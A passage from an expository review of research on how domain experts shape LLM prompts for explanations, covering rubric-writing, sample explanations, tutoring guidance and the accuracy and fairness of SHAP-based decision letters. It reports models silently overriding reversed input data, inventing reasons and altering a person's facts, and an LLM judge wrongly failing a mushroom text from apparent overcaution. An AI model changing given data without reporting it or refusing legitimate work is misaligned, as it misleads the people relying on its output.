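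After reading the responses, all the groups tended to write criteria about features the responses already had. An expert who starts by reading output may therefore miss something that every response leaves out, such as the milk that goes with the cereal.

Measuring agreement shows whether a criterion is clear enough for someone else to apply. The simplest measure is the percentage of cases on which two people agree, but this can be misleading when most responses are acceptable. Cohen's kappa, one of the measures Shah recommends, corrects for agreement by chance:

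$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the observed share of agreements and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. Suppose two dietitians each judge 100 explanations, and each accepts 90. They both accept 82 and both reject 2, so they agree on 84%. But two people who each accepted 90% at random would agree on 82%, so kappa is only 0.11. Between them, the dietitians reject 18 explanations, but they agree on rejecting only 2 of those.

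The experts then discuss their disagreement and turn it into an instruction. For example, one dietitian might call sodium high above 300 mg, while the other uses 20% of the Daily Value, which is 460 mg. Once they notice the difference, they can agree on one cutoff and write it down. The focus groups' template contained both of these cutoffs. The groups reached a consensus through discussion without first judging the explanations separately, so they were less likely to notice the conflict.

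High agreement doesn't prove that a criterion is right. Two dietitians who learned the same outdated cutoff will agree and both be wrong. Shah also estimates that the procedure costs at least three times as much as ordinary prompt writing, and the paper contains no experiment testing what the extra work achieves.

Experts also need to see the effect of their changes. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah et al., 2026) followed a university team that was building a chatbot to advise instructors on teaching. The team asked teaching experts to revise the criteria for an LLM judge, a language model that scores text. Some experts lost track of whether they were evaluating the chatbot or the criteria. They couldn't rerun the judge after an edit to see how its scores changed, and they made only minor edits. One asked to make the changes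 live, as the dietitians had done.

### Letting a model ask the questions

Experts who review output mostly comment on what they see. They may know other useful things that never come up because nobody asks. (Knowledge that they can't put into words even when asked is a harder problem, which a tutoring experiment in the next section addresses.)

*Data Therapist* (Shin, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool in which a language model interviews an expert about a dataset. The tool is meant for people who make charts from unfamiliar data, but someone writing a prompt for explanations needs much of the same background.

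The expert uploads a table, and the model writes 30 questions about it. The screen shows ten questions at a time. At first, five come from the model and five from a standard list, with questions such as who maintains the data. Experts can answer a question, delete it or add a note of their own. After each note or answer, the model writes five follow-up questions. It also checks whether each answer addresses the question and is consistent with what the expert wrote earlier.

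In one example, the tool prompted an expert to explain how the International Monetary Fund (IMF) had affected Argentina's position in a dataset. The expert answered that the IMF generally forces governments into mass layoffs. The tool rejected this because it didn't mention Argentina's position. The expert then wrote that the IMF had influenced the position by imposing austerity measures such as layoffs and spending cuts, and the tool accepted this answer. But an outsider still can't tell from it whether the position went up or down. The check made the expert repeat the words of the question without adding the missing fact, and it couldn't establish whether the answer was true.

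Shin and colleagues compared the tool with a human interviewer. They recruited eight experts, two each from accounting, molecular biology, political science and computer security. In each pair, one expert used the tool for 45 minutes and the other worked with the interviewer. The experts later rated all the notes for informativeness on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Origin of the note | With the tool | With the interviewer |
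|---|---|---|
| Expert, unprompted | 3.61 | 3.47 |
| Answer to the model's question, or help from the interviewer | 3.11 | 3.74 |
| Answer to a question from the standard list | 2.22 | – |

The tool produced more notes, 109 compared with 93, but the interviewer's help led to more informative ones. The interviewer tended to ask about unclear terms and variables, while the model's questions tended to be broad ones about what the data might show. Each group had only four people, so differences between the experts could explain much of this.

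The scale is also a poor guide to what a prompt needs. A score of 1 meant common knowledge, and a 5 meant knowledge that only some specialists have. The 140 mg limit for low-sodium food would score about 3, because any dietitian knows it, yet it was what GPT-4 was missing. Shin and colleagues did not use the notes to generate explanations, so whether such interviews improve explanations remains untested.

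### Keeping the facts with the staff

An expert can also supply the facts for each case and leave only the wording to the model. In *Writing Better Software Explanations*, Obaidi, Kremser and colleagues (2026) built a tool for software staff who answer complaints and questions in app reviews. A staff member enters the user's question and the facts of the answer as bullet points, and GPT-4o-mini drafts a reply. The tool checks the draft against guidelines and offers fixes, but the staff member can edit anything.

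These guidelines came from research and readers, not from the staff. The researchers collected possible features of a good explanation from 11 publications and three interviews, then had 17 people rate 43 of them. The 22 rated useful became recommendations, such as being brief, using frequent paragraphs and naming a contact. Four became things to avoid: humor, romantic language, emojis and irrelevant advertising. The participants preferred text at about newspaper level, whereas the dietitians wanted a fifth-grade level for shoppers. Style rules written for one audience may therefore not suit another.

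The language model was unreliable at checking readability and paragraph breaks, so ordinary code checks those. The model checks the other guidelines, including relevance and tone.

Six practitioners from one company wrote 36 replies from bullet points, half with the tool and half by hand. They took 259 seconds per reply with the tool and 342 without it, though the sample was too small to rule out chance. Seventeen other people each compared 12 pairs of replies. They preferred the tool's version in 117 of 204 comparisons and the handwritten one in 54, with 33 ties.

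Obaidi and colleagues measured satisfaction but not correctness. The staff controlled the input facts and could correct the draft, but the study doesn't show how often the model changed a fact while improving the wording. GPT-4o made this kind of change to one of the degree-planning rules, even though the expert's sentence was right.

### A loop for drafting and revision

These studies use different parts of the same process. A team that wanted to use all of it could work as follows:

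1. Before reading any output, experts write down what a good explanation must contain.
2. Someone drafts a prompt from these criteria and generates explanations for a varied set of cases.
3. At least two experts independently check each explanation against the source data.
4. They discuss their disagreements and record each decision as a rule, a cutoff or an example sentence.
5. Someone revises the prompt and runs it again on all the saved cases, including those that were already fine.
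6. Experts who took no part in the revision compare the first and final versions on new cases, without knowing which is which.

Rerunning the saved cases matters because a change that fixes one explanation can spoil another. In *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025), participants who built up a set of test cases while refining their instructions wrote longer instructions, averaging 9.8 sentences compared with 7.9, and included explicit exceptions more often. Longer instructions aren't necessarily better, as the dietitians' template shows, but saved cases make contradictions easier to find. The cottage cheese case, for example, would have exposed the conflict between the two sodium rules.

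The dietitian study leaves out the final comparison on new cases. Shah makes a similar check optional and does not require rerunning the old cases after a revision. Data Therapist collects the expert's knowledge but stops before anyone drafts a prompt for explanations. The software study has new readers compare the finished texts but leaves out the independent check against the source data.

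## Do explanations improve when experts shape the prompt?

The dietitians did not compare their final template with their first one on new products. Other researchers have directly compared prompts that differed in their sample explanations, their written guidance or who wrote the text.

### What sample explanations change

*Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024) uses GPT-4o to turn SHAP values into narratives. The prompt lists the most influential features of a case, with their values and SHAP values, and includes a sentence on what the underlying model predicts. A user who wants a particular style adds three to five sample explanations. The facts about each case stay the same, so comparing prompts with and without samples isolates their effect.

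The researchers used public data on house prices, school results, mushrooms that may be poisonous and PDF files that may contain malware. They made nine sets of cases and wrote samples for each set in its own style. GPT-4o then wrote a narrative for each of 169 cases with each of 13 versions of the prompt, or 2,197 narratives in all. The researchers used four measures, each with a maximum of 4:

- accuracy: whether the text's claims about the features match the source data
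- completeness: whether the text covers every feature, with its value and direction of influence
- fluency: how closely the text matches the style of the hand-written samples
- conciseness: how short the text is, relative to a limit based on the samples

| Samples in the prompt | Accuracy | Completeness | Fluency | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.00 | 4.00 | 2.47 | 0.85 |
| 1 hand-written | 3.29 | 3.51 | 3.62 | 3.75 |
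| 3 hand-written | 3.11 | 3.42 | 3.69 | 3.71 |
| 5 hand-written | 3.11 | 3.29 | 3.64 | 3.67 |

Each narrative either passes or fails the accuracy test, so these scores are the percentage of narratives that passed. All the narratives passed without samples, compared with 82% with one sample and 78% with five.

The samples clearly changed the style. Without them, GPT-4o wrote that a house's living area raised the price by "16382.07 units", whereas the researchers wanted "about $16,000". When the researchers instead told GPT-4o to sound as natural as possible but gave it no samples, fluency stayed at 2.47.

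The fluency score measures how closely the text resembles the samples, so it can rise without the text becoming clearer to readers or more accurate. With three samples, Mistral-7B, a much smaller model, scored 3.91 for fluency but only 0.98 for accuracy, so about three quarters of its narratives contained errors.

### How much accuracy did the samples cost?

The apparent loss of accuracy depends on an LLM judge, GPT-4o, which scored everything except conciseness. Code calculated conciseness from the word count. For accuracy, the judge received the source data, the narrative and a grading rule. It graded each narrative five times, and the researchers averaged the grades.

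To test the judge, the researchers wrote 50 narratives and labeled them by hand. Sixteen contained deliberate errors, half in the values and half in the directions of influence. The judge's verdict matched the human label on 48 of the 50; it accepted one inaccurate narrative and rejected one accurate one. However, the researchers had edited the judge's prompt until it did well on these same 50 texts, so its agreement on new ones could be lower. None of the categories they tested involved comparisons such as "larger than average", which later caused problems.

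They also tried machine-generated samples. A program had GPT-4o write new narratives, starting from the hand-written ones, and kept only those that the judge gave full marks for accuracy, completeness and fluency, and at least 3.5 for conciseness. This should remove mistakes that the model might otherwise copy from a hand-written sample.

Zytek and colleagues report an accuracy of 3.80 for prompts with one hand-written sample and either one or three machine-generated ones. That figure can't be an average over all nine sets, because the scores they published for each set under these two prompts include a 0 for one of the PDF sets. Even if the other eight had scored a perfect 4, the average would be only 3.56. The nine published scores average about 3.21, slightly below the 3.29 for a single hand-written sample.

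Other rows show a smaller benefit. Adding five machine-generated samples to five hand-written ones raised accuracy from 3.11 to 3.38, or by about 7 percentage points. But the same judge chose the samples and scored the results, so part of this gain may come from fitting the judge's preferences.

Two of the nine sets, one about mushrooms and the one about PDFs that scored 0, account for 88% of the lost accuracy points. The other seven average 3.88, so 97% of their narratives passed.

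At least some of the mushroom failures were the judge's mistakes. In one case, the SHAP values showed that a lack of odor and a broad gill both made a mushroom more likely to be poisonous. The narrative reported this correctly, but the judge gave it 0. The researchers speculate that GPT-4o's safety training made it overcautious about poisonous mushrooms.

The PDF failures are harder to interpret. The samples for that set describe files with words like "large" and "fewer", and GPT-4o imitated this wording. Neither the narrative prompt nor the judge's prompt contained the averages needed to check such words, and Zytek and colleagues suspect that the judge therefore marked them as errors.

 

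That can't be the whole explanation, because a sample from the other PDF set also calls a file's size "larger", and that set got full marks for accuracy. The judge was inconsistent, but it wasn't clearly wrong to reject such words. For example, one sample calls a total size of 7 KB large, and a model that copies the word without knowing the average size is guessing. Zytek and colleagues propose adding averages to the prompt, as Van den Bulck and colleagues did for the loan letter.

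The prompts with only hand-written samples have no scores by set. If the pattern was the same there, the samples lowered accuracy by about three percentage points on most sets and also caused whatever part of the mushroom and PDF failures was real. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models would probably lose less accuracy. But even a better model would need to be given the average file size to judge whether 7 KB is large for a file in the dataset.

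### Samples compared with written rules

Cedro and Martens (2026), in *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*, reran Explingo with a later model, GPT-4.1, on 30 predictions from each of six datasets. They compared the original prompt, which includes samples, with one without samples and one with four written rules. The rules ask for a beginning, middle and end; explicit causes and effects; fluent prose without lists; and varied vocabulary with active verbs.

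The original samples were single long sentences, and GPT-4.1 mostly produced the same. Without the samples, it wrote several sentences. The version with the rules scored significantly better than the original on a measure of how much sentence order matters. But a single sentence has no order to measure, so the researchers automatically ranked the original last. They found no significant difference on any measure between the version with rules and the version with neither rules nor samples, but with six datasets, their test could detect only large differences.

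All these measures concern style. For one loan applicant, however, Cedro and Martens print the texts beside the SHAP values, so a reader can check the directions of influence. A positive value pushes the prediction toward bad credit risk:

| Feature | SHAP value | Text with samples | Text without samples | Text with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit amount, 3,632 | +0.13 | Raises risk | Raises risk | Raises risk |
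| Age, 22 | −0.12 | Lowers risk | Raises risk | Lowers risk |
| Renting | −0.04 | Lowers risk | Raises risk | Raises risk |
| Loan length, 24 months | −0.03 | Lowers risk | Raises risk | Raises risk |
| Sex, female | −0.03 | Lowers risk | Raises risk | Lowers risk |

Only the text with samples gives the correct direction for all five features. It is also the dullest, saying that one feature "increases the predicted value" and four decrease it without explaining what the predicted value is. The text with rules reads far better, but it reverses two directions and concludes that the credit amount tipped the prediction toward higher risk, even though the classifier had predicted a good risk.

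We can't tell from one applicant how often this happens. But the example suggests that a rigid sample might sometimes protect accuracy, because a sentence that sorts features into two groups leaves little room for an invented reason. "Renting lowers the risk" sounds odd, so a model asked to explain causes may replace it with something more plausible.

### Knowledge that experts cannot articulate

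Samples might also pass on knowledge that an expert couldn't state as a rule. Researchers call this tacit knowledge, which the philosopher Michael Polanyi summed up in 1966 as "we can know more than we can tell". An experienced teacher may respond well to a pupil's mistake without being able to list the steps involved. A record of the teacher's responses might contain this knowledge, which interviews would miss.

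Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, tested this with math tutoring for first to fifth graders. They used real conversations that end with a student's mistake, each paired with a novice tutor's reply and the reply an expert teacher would have given instead.

The articulated guidance comes from an earlier research team, which interviewed four expert tutors and condensed their answers into three steps: infer the type of error, choose a strategy and identify the intention behind it. For the extracted guidance, GPT-4o read 320 of the conversations, compared the novice and expert replies, and wrote down the steps the experts seemed to follow. GPT-4o also wrote separate guidance without seeing any conversations.

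They then gave each kind of guidance to GPT-4o and had it reply to students in 122 new conversations. GPT-4o also scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness, caring and sounding human, and the researchers averaged the three scores:

| Guidance in the prompt | Gain over no guidance |
|---|---|
| Articulated by experts, three steps | +0.47 |
| Written by GPT-4o without conversations | +0.43 |
| Extracted from conversations, three steps | +0.62 |
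| Extracted from conversations, any number of steps | +0.72 |

Any guidance was better than none. The extracted guidance scored 0.25 points higher than the articulated guidance when GPT-4o could choose the number of steps. Limiting GPT-4o to three steps lowered the extracted guidance's score by 0.09, and its remaining lead could have been due to chance. The articulated guidance did no better than the advice GPT-4o wrote without any expert material.

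The 0.25-point gain came mainly from tone. Extracted guidance raised caring by 0.45 points, compared with 0.17 for usefulness and 0.12 for sounding human. The gain in usefulness could be chance. The wording of the guidance probably explains this pattern. One extracted step is to begin by acknowledging the student's effort. In the articulated version, "Encourage the student" is one option in a long list of strategies, with no advice on when to use it.

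Cho and colleagues take the result as support for Polanyi, arguing that the experts knew more than they could tell the interviewers. But a tutor can easily say "praise the effort first", and many do. The researchers also tested general tips from two American universities' web pages, one of which advises showing that you care. Overall, replies using these tips scored about as well as those using the extracted guidance. The experts' advice may therefore have lost its warmth because the interviewers turned it into a list of options, not because the experts couldn't express it.

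The same comparison gives better evidence that the conversations contained something specific to teaching math. The extracted guidance scored 0.40 and 0.60 points higher for usefulness than the two sets of general tips. It had no such advantage for caring, and one set of general tips scored significantly higher.

### Can GPT-4o judge a tutor?

GPT-4o wrote the extracted guidance, the replies and the scores, so it may have favored its own way of writing. It scored the experts' own replies 0.68 points lower than the replies it wrote with the best guidance, and about the same as those it wrote without guidance. But the unguided replies could be poor teaching. When a student gave 99 as the answer to 6 × 9 + 2, GPT-4o without guidance solved the whole problem and gave the answer, 56.

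The researchers compared the judge's scores with ratings of 40 replies by eight people with tutoring experience. The rank correlation was 0.71 overall, where 1 means both sets of scores put the replies in the same order and 0 means the orders are unrelated. It was 0.79 for caring and 0.54 for usefulness, so the judge agreed less with the human raters on the measure closest to learning. The main results were the same when Grok 4 Fast, another company's model, scored the replies.

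Repeating the whole experiment with Anthropic's Claude models gave partly different results. With Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, extracted guidance still beat articulated guidance, but it was not significantly better than guidance the models wrote without the conversations. With the much older Claude 3 Haiku, articulated guidance worked better than extracted guidance, which was no better than no guidance. A weak model may be unable to learn from the conversations, while a stronger one may already know most of what they contain. Arithmetic teaching is widely documented, however, so a stronger model may not have the same prior knowledge of a lender's internal practices.

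### The same guidance for human novices

In a second experiment, people without math tutoring experience wrote the replies. The researchers recruited 500 participants online and analyzed data from 456 after excluding those who ignored the instructions or failed an attention check. Each participant saw three worked examples and then replied to five students. Four of the five groups also received one of the kinds of guidance.

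GPT-4o scored these replies for usefulness and caring, and the researchers compared the scores with those of expert replies to the same mistakes. Novices without guidance scored 0.84 points below the experts. The gap was 0.43 with articulated guidance and about the same with GPT-4o's own advice or the three-step extracted version. With the full extracted guidance, novices scored 0.09 points above the experts, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

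The full extracted guidance was 0.52 points better than the articulated guidance. The difference was again mostly in caring, where it was 0.82 points, and there was no significant difference in usefulness. Around 60% of the novices who received the extracted guidance opened with a phrase such as "Great job" or "Good try", compared with around 40% of those who received GPT-4o's own advice. A brief, concrete instruction evidently changed what people wrote, but no students read the replies, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have learned more.

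These are also tutoring replies, not explanations of a decision. A tutor can choose among many good replies, but a refusal letter has to match the reasons in its source data. A kind opening sentence might make the letter easier to read, but it would not make those reasons more accurate.

### Better scores without better learning

In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) tested whether explanations helped people learn. Participants had to find a faulty gate, one of the components in an electrical circuit. They could supply power at a chosen point and see whether a lightbulb turned on. The best first test splits the possible faults into two groups of nearly equal size, because either result rules out about half of them.

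A program learned this strategy from examples and expressed it as logical rules. Two language models specialized in code described the rules in plain English, and another model combined the descriptions into an explanation. Three LLM judges scored the explanations from 1 to 10. The researchers then reviewed the highest-scoring ones and chose the texts for learners.

The researchers also used this method to explain a board game and a sorting task from earlier studies, where experts had written templates by hand. The judges rated the model-written explanations significantly higher. But their instructions listed depth, creativity and level of detail as criteria, and the templates were short captions for pictures, such as "You select this territory and obtain 2 pairs". The judges' prompt had no place for the pictures.

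For the trial, the researchers recruited 150 people online and excluded six who took unusually long. Of the 144 who remained, 40 learned without explanations, 62 received the model-written explanations and 42 received short ones written by experts. All practiced on circuits and saw visual feedback. They then took tests on circuits and on two related problems, one about water flow and one about searching a list. The explanations appeared only during the circuit practice, so the water-flow and list-search tests measured whether people could transfer the strategy.

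The groups did not differ significantly on any of the three tests, but the trial could have missed a modest benefit. With groups of 40 and 62, a standard comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.57 standard deviations. The result still contradicts any expectation that the judges' high scores would mean a large improvement.

Ai and colleagues suspect that the model-written explanations were too long for a fairly simple task. The expert explains how to choose a test in 38 words. The learner notes the sizes of the two groups for each possible test, then chooses the test whose smaller group is largest. The model's explanation is more than 300 words long and introduces a "Test Point Evaluator", a "Circuit Divider", a "Group Size Calculator" and an "Optimal Test Finder".

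Inaccuracy may have been part of the trouble. In the expert's text, one group for a test at point C contains the gates whose current all flows into C. In the model-written text that the researchers chose, that group contains the gates that get all their power from C, which lie on the opposite side of C. Choosing from finished texts did not prevent this error. The judges could also miss errors. They gave 8, 6 and 9 out of 10 to another explanation whose method fails on many circuits.

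The short expert-written explanations may have helped some people. Among the 56 participants who did best on their first trial, those who received these explanations outperformed both other groups on circuits by about one standard deviation. The model-written explanations gave this subgroup no advantage over learning alone. But the researchers looked for this pattern after finding no overall effect, and they tried several other ways of dividing the participants. With fewer than 20 people per group on average, the finding needs to be tested in a new trial.

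### Which expert contribution has support?

The best-supported way for experts to improve explanations is to supply information the model lacks. A model has to guess the dietitians' sodium cutoff or the average size of a PDF file if the prompt leaves them out. In the degree-planning system, GPT-4o measurably covered more of the solver's reasons when its prompt listed how they were connected. The Claude results suggest that expert material adds little if the model already knows it.

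Sample explanations are a reliable way to control length and style. A lender that wants thousands of letters in the same form has good reason to use them, but should check that the source data supports every kind of statement in the samples. If a loan is described as "longer than average" in a sample, the prompt needs to include the average loan length. In the Explingo results, one sample was enough for most of the change in style, so there is little reason to add many.

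The evidence for prescribing a structure is weaker. Prescribing three steps did slightly worse than leaving the number open, and written rules about narrative form had no detectable effect beyond that of removing the samples. A short explanation focused on one decision rule looks promising, but the subgroup result is the only evidence for it. A warmer tone raises an LLM judge's scores, and human tutors recognize it too, but none of these studies shows that it helps a reader understand a decision.

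They also don't show that experts have to write the samples. The Explingo researchers wrote their own samples about houses and mushrooms, and nobody compared these with samples by an appraiser or a mycologist. To test this directly, researchers could have experts and laypeople write samples for the same cases, generate new explanations from each set using the same source data, and compare the errors in those explanations and what readers learn from them.

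## How often do explanations misstate the data they are given?

A lender that uses a language model to write explanation letters needs to know how many of them are wrong. Errors are easiest to count in narratives built on SHAP values, because the prompt gives each feature's value, the direction of its influence and its rank in importance, and the text should repeat them. Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024) proposed a score for each of these in *How good is my story?*, and Van den Bulck and colleagues later used the scores to compare five language models.

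Value, sign and rank accuracy share one formula:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{correct statements}}{\text{statements that could be extracted}}$$

To check many texts, the researchers have a second language model read each narrative and record the value, direction and rank given for every feature, leaving a blank where the text gives none. Ordinary code then compares these entries with the source data, ignoring any blanks.

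### Scoring a narrative by hand

Suppose a language model receives the three SHAP values from the invented loan case and writes:

> We refused your application mainly because your checking account holds less than 200 marks. The 36-month term you asked for and your credit history also counted against you.

| Feature | Source data | Value | Sign | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan length | 48 months, +0.20, first | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
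| Checking account | 0–200 marks, +0.10, second | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Credit history | All loans repaid, −0.05, third | Not stated | Wrong | Right |

One of the two values in the letter is correct, so its value accuracy is 50%. Its sign accuracy is 67% (two out of three), and its rank accuracy is 33%.

The letter made only one ranking mistake, swapping the first two features, but its rank score looks worst because a swap counts as two errors. The formula would count two errors even if the SHAP values were 0.101 and 0.100 and the order hardly mattered. The sign error is more serious, because the applicant may now try to repair a credit history that was already helping.

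A model can also raise its score by leaving things out. Without the words "36-month", the letter would have a value accuracy of 100%. Researchers therefore separately measure how many of the important features a text mentions.

### How well do people do?

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues had four language models explain 60 predictions about football awards, German loans and students' results. Members of the research team also wrote a narrative for each prediction by hand, from the same data and instructions:

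| Writer | Value accuracy | Sign accuracy | Rank accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research team | 93–95% | 97–98% | 94–97% |
| Language models | 96–100% | 96–100% | 82–98% |

The models' ranges cover all four models and four repeated runs. The human texts were the same in every run, so their ranges show only the variation caused by the extraction step. The human writers were also told to avoid exact decimals, which may have lowered their value accuracy if the check counted rounded figures as errors.

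The automatic check flagged 8 of the 60 human narratives for a wrong direction or rank. The researchers read these and found that one was fine, while the other seven contained a real mistake or were too vague to show the direction or rank. So about one in nine narratives was wrong or unclear, even though the writers study explanations professionally and had the data in front of them.

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues also tested how much the instructions matter. With a short prompt that contained all the data but little guidance on how to use it, the models' sign accuracy was between 77% and 92%. With a longer prompt that included an instruction to make each feature's rank and direction clear, sign accuracy rose to between 96% and 99%. Some of this gain may come from clearer wording, because a direction that the extraction model can't identify also lowers the score. But clearer wording also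 helps readers, and such an instruction is easy to add.

### Five models and 400 unfavorable decisions

The experiment by Van den Bulck and colleagues is larger and uses some newer models. They trained a classifier on each of four datasets, without giving it protected attributes such as sex, age or race. They then picked 100 people from each dataset for whom the prediction was bad enough to trigger an unfavorable decision:

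| Dataset | Predicted outcome | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| German loan applicants | Bad credit risk | No loan |
| Employees in Saudi Arabia | Leaving the company | No promotion |
| Secondary-school students in Portugal | Failing the final year | Remedial classes |
| Law students | Failing the bar exam | No admission to law school |

The decisions are hypothetical, except for those on loans. The prompts had the same five parts as the one for the refused loan, from the background on the dataset to the writing task. The task required a text of at most 250 words that explained how each of the three features had contributed to the decision.

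These scores are for the prompt version that included the protected attributes. The last column is calculated from the sign accuracy, as explained below.

| Language model | Value accuracy | Sign accuracy | Rank accuracy | All three signs right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% | 84% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% | 72% |
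| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% | 44% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% | 36% |

All five models copied values well. The smaller ones had more trouble with directions than with values, probably because they can copy a value from the prompt unchanged but have to translate a minus sign into words such as "worked in your favor".

A reader receives a whole letter, so the share of letters with no wrong directions matters more than the share of correct directions. If errors are independent, the probability that a letter about three features gets every direction right is the sign accuracy cubed, which is about 96% for Claude (0.986³) and about 36% for GPT-4o mini (0.712³).

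Errors are probably not independent, since some cases are harder than others. If most of the mistakes are in the same few narratives, more of the others are correct. For GPT-4o mini, the true share of correct narratives could be anywhere from 14% to 71%. For Claude, it must be between 96% and 99%, so assuming independence makes little difference. A lender that used Claude to write 1,000 letters a week could still expect about 40 of them to get a direction wrong.

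The researchers checked the extractions that Grok 4.20, the extraction model, made from 100 narratives and found 94 fully correct. Only one of the six errors concerned a direction, out of roughly 300 directions. This error rate is far too low to explain GPT-4o mini's score, but it could explain part of Claude's 1.4% error rate.

### Why a model contradicts its data

The most common kind of plausible falsehood was to present a favorable feature as a reason for the unfavorable decision, which accounted for 86% of the sign errors. The smaller models did this with 51–59% of favorable features, compared with 3% for Claude.

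Together, these percentages imply that roughly 40% of the top three features were favorable. A program that always wrote "this counted against you" would therefore have had a sign accuracy of about 60%, only about 11 points below GPT-4o mini's.

The researchers identified two ways the errors arise. In one, the model follows its expectations about a feature instead of the data. For the Saudi employees, having one to five years of work experience always lowered the predicted risk of leaving. GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases, on the grounds that greater experience "correlates with stability and commitment". This may well be true of employees in general, but the classifier had learned a different pattern.

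Misleading labels made the problem worse. In the German data, many good applicants have a credit history labeled "critical", and the classifier treated that label as favorable, along with having no checking account and having no savings or an unknown amount. GPT-4o mini never described these three values correctly, while Claude and GPT-4.1 did so 80–94% of the time. A credit officer who knows what the bank means by "critical" could replace the label with a plain description before the data goes to any model, though nobody has measured how many errors this would prevent.

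Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues produced the same kind of error on purpose. They reversed the SHAP values' signs and order of importance before giving them to the language models, so that scoring more goals, for example, seemed to lower a football team's chance of an award. A model that followed the false data would have matched the original signs only about 4% of the time, but the models matched them between 15% and 31% of the time. They had restored many of the original signs, most often for a student's past failures, which are hard to present as an advantage.

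In that experiment, the models' expectations were right and the data was wrong. But a model that corrects a false table without reporting the change will also alter an accurate one that looks odd, which will hide any quirk the classifier learned from old records.

In the other kind of error, nothing important in the data supports the decision, so the model makes up a reason. For 33% of the Portuguese students, the three largest SHAP values all pointed toward passing. In these cases, Ministral 14B and Mistral Large described some of these strengths as risks. They told students who had never failed a class that "your record shows you've faced challenges in the past".

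A student could qualify for remedial classes even when every important factor counted in their favor, and there was a truthful explanation for this. In this dataset, the threshold for remedial classes was a predicted 10% risk of failing. If the average predicted risk is 30% and a student's good record lowers it to 12%, the student is still above the threshold. The same thing can happen when many small factors outweigh three large ones. Van den Bulck and colleagues set the threshold low to get enough cases, so the situation may be rarer in practice. Code can detect it by checking the signs of the three largest factors, and an expert could write a separate template for it.

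GPT-4o mini also sometimes changed the facts about a person. It replaced an employee's details with the most common value among accepted employees, which the prompt listed alongside the employee's own, then adapted the explanation to fit. As a result, employees who had received job offers from other companies read that they "have had limited external offers", which might suggest "a lack of confidence". Comparison figures help a model judge whether 48 months is a long loan, but the model can also mistake them for the person's own data.

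### Who gets the wrong explanation?

GPT-4o mini's mistake about work experience affected women more than men, although it did not depend on sex. Among the Saudi employees, 53% of the women and 26% of the men had one to five years of experience. GPT-4o mini gave the right direction for the most important feature in 37% of the women's narratives and 70% of the men's. It did so in 34% of the narratives for employees aged 21 to 30 and 67% of those for older employees.

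To find the cause of such gaps, the researchers generated the narratives from prompts that included the person's real protected attributes, left them out, or replaced one with a false value. When they labeled young employees as older, accuracy barely changed, from 34% to 32%. The errors therefore came from the rest of the employee's record, not from the age label.

Hiding protected attributes doesn't solve the problem, because the years of experience remain in the prompt and trigger the error. Students in poor health were similarly more likely to have three favorable features, so they received more invented reasons even when the prompt didn't mention their health.

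Hiding the attributes sometimes made the explanations less accurate. Without them, GPT-4o mini replaced the employee's real value in 20 of 38 cases, compared with 6 when the prompt included them. Its value accuracy for women fell from 96% to 84%. Ministral 14B's sign accuracy for young employees, however, was higher without the attributes. The researchers don't explain these changes, and a lender could hardly have predicted them without testing the exact model and prompt it planned to use.

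The study found 19 significant gaps in accuracy between groups or conditions, none of them in narratives by Claude or GPT-4.1. Those two models made too few errors for large gaps to appear. However, many of the groups had only about 50 people, so the tests could have missed small gaps.

The protected attributes had more effect on what the models mentioned and on their tone. Claude's narratives for law school applicants often included a statement that race and gender had played no role. This statement appeared in 38% of narratives for non-white applicants and 12% of those for white applicants, and relabeling the non-white applicants as white lowered their figure to 10%. The statement was true, but it took up part of the 250 words. Narratives that included it covered about 11% of the features outside the top three, compared with 24% for those without it. GPT-4.1 used less positive wording for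 boys than for girls, and the difference disappeared when the prompt left out the student's sex.

Hiding protected attributes mostly removed these differences in coverage and tone, and using a more accurate model removed the differences in accuracy. Only Claude and GPT-4.1 with the attributes hidden showed no significant gap between groups. The most accurate models were also the most expensive, so Van den Bulck and colleagues worry that institutions with less money will give people worse explanations.

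Each letter costs little, however. At the rates the researchers list, a prompt of 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and a reply of 350 would cost less than a cent with Claude. Privacy may be a bigger obstacle. A bank that won't send applicants' details to another company has to run a model on its own computers, and the small model best suited to this, Ministral 14B, was among the least accurate in the study.

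### Mentioning a factor and getting it right

Every model in the fairness study mentioned at least 94% of the top three features. GPT-4o mini mentioned 97% of them but got 29% of the directions wrong. Checking only whether the important features were named would have passed most of its narratives.

Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues (2026), in *NEURON*, measured this difference with a system that predicts whether a patient in intensive care with acute heart failure will die in the hospital, then explains the prediction. To guard against errors, the researchers collected cutoffs for the measurements from the medical literature, much as the dietitians had supplied one for sodium. They also used code to write out each feature's value and direction in words before passing them to the language model, and their prompt had strict rules for every section of the text.

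They generated the explanation 30 times from the same patient data, using a model with 14 billion parameters, and calculated two scores:

- **Coverage:** the features that the narratives mentioned carried 94% of the weight of the important SHAP values.
- **Completeness:** the narratives gave the name, value and direction correctly for 72% of the features they had to include.

The invented loan letter mentions all three features, so its coverage is 100%. But its completeness is only 33%, because the checking account is the only feature with both the right value and the right direction.

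The hospital test counts a missing value the same as a wrong one, so the remaining 28% isn't an error rate. The researchers also recalculated the SHAP values before scoring each narrative, while the language model always worked from the original set. The two sets were very similar, but some features may have failed only because the values differed.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues report that the language model kept adding information that was in none of its sources, despite the rules. A smaller model with 4 billion parameters did worse. In some runs, its output listed the patient as receiving two heart drugs, dobutamine and dopamine, even though the data marked each with a 0 and the prompt defined 0 as "not given".

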